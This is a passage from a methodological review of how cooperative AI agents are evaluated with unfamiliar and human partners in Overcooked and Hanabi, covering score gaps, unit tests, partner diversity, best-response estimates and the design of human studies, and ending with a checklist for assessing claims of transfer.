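| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 2 | 259 / 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 0 | 277 / 276 | 1 |
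| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 118 | 269 / 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 61 | 200 / 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 104 | 184 / 140 | 44 |

In Counter Circuit, the gap fell from 104 to 44 points, and the score with new partners more than doubled. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage causes most of the gap in Overcooked. The evidence is strongest in Forced Coordination, where the gap nearly disappeared. In Coordination Ring, 71 of the original 118 points remained, perhaps because of conventions or because the saved situations were incomplete. The saved situations also came from games with the same group of agents that later served as test partners, an advantage the method wouldn't have with a true stranger.

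Practice with a human clone also exposes an agent to more varied situations, so any improvement in coordination may come from that variety rather than from the demonstrators' behaviour. A fair comparison would include an agent trained by self-play starting from situations in the same human recordings. If the agent that practised with the clone still coordinated better, that would be better evidence that the demonstrators' behaviour helped.

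Human data doesn't guarantee that training covers the situations people create. Gessler and colleagues played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released, including the one trained with a model that imitated human players. When people left plates on several counters in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, the agents stopped making progress. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up the same onion and putting it down.

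### Kitchens that require a shared protocol

OvercookedV2 makes coordination harder by limiting what each cook can see and showing the recipe to only one of them. Gessler and colleagues designed three kinds of kitchen around this difference in knowledge:

- In the Grounded Coordination kitchens, the cook who knows the recipe can pay a few points to press a button that shows it to the other. Pairs trained together can avoid the cost by inventing a free signal, such as an onion on the middle counter, but a stranger won't understand it.
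- The Test-Time Protocol Formation kitchens have no button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct. If a stranger sees an onion on the counter, guesses a recipe and gets it right, the pair can use the same signal next time.
- In the Demo Cook kitchens, the cooks get neither a button nor feedback. The cook who knows the recipe can put the right ingredient in the pot, and the other has to understand why.

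In the second kind of kitchen, a fixed signal is not enough because the partner may have learned a different one, so the pair has to agree on a protocol during the game. The table shows average scores for the simpler kitchen of each kind, first with the training partner and then with a new partner. Scores can be negative because the pair loses points for wrong deliveries.

| Training method | Grounded Coordination | Protocol Formation | Demo Cook |
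|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| Self-play, varied starts | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 170 / 112 |
| Other-play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |

Varied starts helped most in Demo Cook, where an ingredient in the pot is informative whatever the partner's habits are. They helped much less in Protocol Formation, where no method averaged more than 6 points with new partners. Fictitious Co-Play had the smallest gaps in all three kitchens, but mainly because its scores were low with every partner.

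Gessler and colleagues did not test agents trained on demonstrations. The best demonstrations for the Protocol Formation kitchens would probably be recordings of strangers' first few games together, because they would include wrong guesses and corrections.

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem to a card game. Two players point at any of five cards for seven steps, then each secretly picks one, and they score only if the picks match. Each player sees the cards in a different order and with different colours, so "always pick red" doesn't work. The paper's method lets each agent see which part of the scene its partner is attending to. It had the highest cross-play scores in this game, a foraging game and the simpler Demo Cook kitchen. But the partners were agents with the same attention channel, which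 a human player would not automatically provide.

### Testing one situation at a time

Average scores can also miss rare failures. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) adapts unit tests from software engineering, which check a program on specific difficult inputs. Each test puts an Overcooked agent in a situation where a person could easily say what it should do.

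Some tests check how the agent responds to the state of the kitchen, such as a finished soup left on a counter. Others check how it responds to its partner, who may be blocking the onions or waiting for the agent to move. A third group is meant to require memory, because the agent has to notice that its partner has stopped playing or is acting at random. Knott and colleagues ran 50 trials with varied starting positions and recorded how often the agent succeeded.

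None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65% on the tests. Starting some training games from situations in human recordings raised the test scores. But the average score with 20 held-out partners stayed the same for agents that had practised with human clones, and fell for agents that had practised with hand-designed models of people. Judged by that average alone, the new starts would have seemed useless or harmful.

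A hand-designed planner passed 75% of the test suite's memory tests although it kept almost no record of the past, so passing them doesn't prove that an agent has recognised what kind of partner it has. Knott and colleagues also left out situations where the right action depends on the partner's style. Those are the situations where conventions matter, so the tests measure general competence better than they measure agreement between partners.

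### Choosing a varied set of partners

A test with many similar partners mostly measures the same skill repeatedly. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) choose test partners by how differently an agent must act to work well with each one. They first train many partners with private rewards, then train a best response to each partner, as in the CooT experiments. They then count how often each best response takes actions such as picking up a dish or filling a pot.

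If $\theta_i$ is the list of counts for best response $i$, the similarity of two best responses is $K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j$. The diversity of a set is the determinant of the table of similarities:

$$\text{BR-Div} = \det(K)$$

This diversity score equals $1-c^2$ for two best responses, where $c$ is their similarity and the lists are scaled to length one. The score is 0 if the best responses are identical, 0.19 if their similarity is 0.9, and 1 if their similarity is 0. A cook who avoids dishes and a cook who strongly prefers handling onions may look very different, but if both need someone to fetch dishes, the second adds little to the test. ZSC-Eval searches for the set with the highest diversity and adds half-trained versions of the chosen partners to vary their skill.

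The agent's final score is its share of the best response's score, averaged over the middle half of the results. Using only the middle half makes the average more stable, but it drops the worst quarter of results, where a complete clash of conventions would appear.

Wang and colleagues checked whether their partners ranked five training methods in the same order as people did, using a rank correlation in which 1 means identical orders.

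| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Clone of human players | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The results favour ZSC-Eval, but with five methods, swapping just two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. The self-play agents' low correlation in Counter Circuit is more convincing, because ranking the methods with them puts people's fourth-ranked method first.

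Agents achieved a smaller share of the best possible score with expert partners than with moderate ones. Raw scores can hide this, since a team with an expert often delivers more soup even if the agent wastes much of the expert's ability.

### When the best response is not the best

Both the shortfall and the share require a best response, which researchers can usually only estimate, and the estimate can be too low. *JaxAHT* (2026), which introduces a software library for ad hoc teamwork, gives an example. Its researchers trained a separate agent with each test partner for 10 million steps, then tested all these agents with every partner and took the highest score for each partner as the best possible. Some agents trained with varied partners beat that score with a partner they had never trained with. The researchers suggest that skills learned with many partners carry over, while a single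 partner can be hard to learn from.

If the true best score is 100 but the estimate is 80, an agent that scores 72 appears to reach 90% of the maximum instead of 72%. If the estimate is too low for only some partners, those partners also count too much in the average. *JaxAHT* raised its estimates whenever an agent beat them, but the real maximum could be higher still. CooT's share of the best-response score may be overstated for the same reason.

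The study also shows how much a ranking can depend on the effort put into tuning and training each method. For most methods and tasks, the researchers tried 140 combinations of training settings and chose the best one using partners that appeared in neither training nor the final test. They then trained methods of the same type for the same number of steps. Scores varied widely with the settings, and no method won every task. Fictitious Co-Play was among the strongest, although several of the other methods were designed to improve on it. Earlier studies may have found larger improvements partly because they tuned the new method more carefully than the old one.

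### What a proxy leaves out

Many Overcooked studies, including the state-blocking study and *JaxAHT*, use test partners that are clones trained on Carroll and colleagues' small collection of recordings. If an agent also trained with a clone from this collection, its training and test partners come from the same population, even if the two clones learned from different games.

Clones are least reliable when a game goes wrong. In Hanabi, Dizdarević and colleagues found that teams that included plain clones tended to coordinate very well or fail completely, so their average score reflected neither outcome. An agent could score well with such a clone by avoiding situations the clone handles badly, but that skill may not help much with a person.

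A proxy can also lack conventions that people rarely use. Fukushima and Puphal studied hints that point to a card other than the one they touch. Plays that followed such hints made up about 4% of human plays in one collection of Hanabi games and 2% in another. When the hint named a colour, those plays failed far less often than the hint's literal content would predict. None of the artificial agents they studied learned to use these hints nearly as well as people did. A clone that missed these hints would still predict most human moves, so the problem would barely show in its overall accuracy.

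Most proxies also can't learn during a game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* replaced the partner mid-game, but neither partner learned anything about the agent, so this tested only whether the agent noticed a change. Simmons and colleagues plan to compare how agents rank in cross-play with how they rank in games with people, which would directly test how well cross-play, the cheaper measure, predicts results with people.

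### What changes when people take part

People get better at a game during a study. Siu and colleagues, for example, saw Hanabi scores rise over a session. If scores rise by 5 points per game, an agent that always plays sixth gets a 25-point advantage over an equally good agent that always plays first. Randomizing the order removes this bias on average, and counterbalancing removes it more reliably by giving each agent every position about equally often. With either method, participants still gain experience, and someone who has already played with several agents is no longer meeting an AI partner for the first time.

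Most participants are also paid volunteers who play short games in a web browser. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), an earlier paper on TALENTS, excluded inactive participants and those who failed attention checks. This makes the data cleaner, but it also removes partners who stop playing, one of the hard cases in Knott and colleagues' tests. The researchers also slowed their agents to human speed, so the results don't show how people would cope with a faster partner.

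Questionnaires add useful information, but each additional rating is another chance of a false positive. The TALENTS study measured workload, fluency, trust, coordination and satisfaction, and reported significant differences between agents in fluency (p = 0.02) and trust (p = 0.04). With five ratings, a strict correction for multiple comparisons would require p-values below 0.01, and neither result would pass.

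Percentages can also exaggerate differences in ratings. Yang and colleagues report that people rated PIP's coordination at 5.01 and another agent's at 3.68, and describe this as a 36% increase. If the rating scale starts at 1, renumbering it to start at 0 would turn the same answers into a 50% increase. The difference would still be 1.33 points, which is easier to interpret.

High scores can also hide a lack of teamwork because people make up for a poor partner. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, count how often one player's action makes the other's possible. In their notation, $\text{add}(a_j)$ is what player $j$'s action makes true and $\text{pre}(a_i)$ is what player $i$'s later action requires. The two actions depend on each other if

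$$\text{add}(a_j) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i)$$

One measure of teamwork in Overcooked counts exchanges, such as one cook putting an onion on the counter and the other picking it up. An exchange counts only if the onion ends up in a served soup and the cooks don't just pass it back and forth. Biswas and colleagues paired leading Overcooked agents with people and with models of people, and found few such exchanges. Teams with high scores didn't necessarily have more of them. A low count may reflect a sensible plan in which each cook makes their own soup. It is a problem when one cook keeps offering onions and the other ignores them.

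### One study with several measures

The state-blocking study combines several of these measures. It tested seven training methods with clones of human players and with 40 people in all five standard kitchens. Each person played 35 one-minute games in counterbalanced order, without knowing which method had produced the agent. The agents came from five training runs per method, so one lucky run could not decide the result.

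After each game, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they and the agent had coordinated. The software also counted collisions per delivery. State blocking scored highest in every kitchen with both clones and people, and it had the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings. A weakness in a single measure could not easily explain all of these results.

The measures aren't fully independent, however, because collisions are counted per delivery. Ten collisions come to five per delivery if a team serves two soups but only two if it serves five, so a higher-scoring agent looks smoother even if it bumps into people just as often. The researchers also tuned state blocking separately for each kitchen but followed the published implementations of earlier methods, which may have widened state blocking's lead. By the end of 35 games, the participants were no longer beginners. The study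 also included no agent trained as a best response to a human clone, so it can't show whether demonstrations would have helped.

CECP's ranking was also the same across the different kinds of test partner. Zhang and colleagues found it the best of their methods in cross-play, with human clones and with people.

### A checklist for claims of transfer

- Find out where the test partners came from. Partners from the same recordings, website or training method as the training partners are a much easier test than strangers with other habits.
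- Look for the actual scores behind any gap, percentage or rating, and for the score with the worst partner.
- If the claim is that demonstrators taught coordination, look for a comparison agent that practised in equally varied situations without copying or modelling them.
- Check that the competing methods had similar amounts of training and tuning.
- If the results are shares of a best response, ask how the researchers estimated it and whether any agent beat it.
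- In studies with people, check how much practice they had, whether the order was balanced and whom the researchers excluded.
- Compare the score with what happened during play. A person may have done most of the work or learned to stay out of the agent's way.
- If the players' interests can conflict, check what the partners earned and whether any of them tried to exploit the agent.
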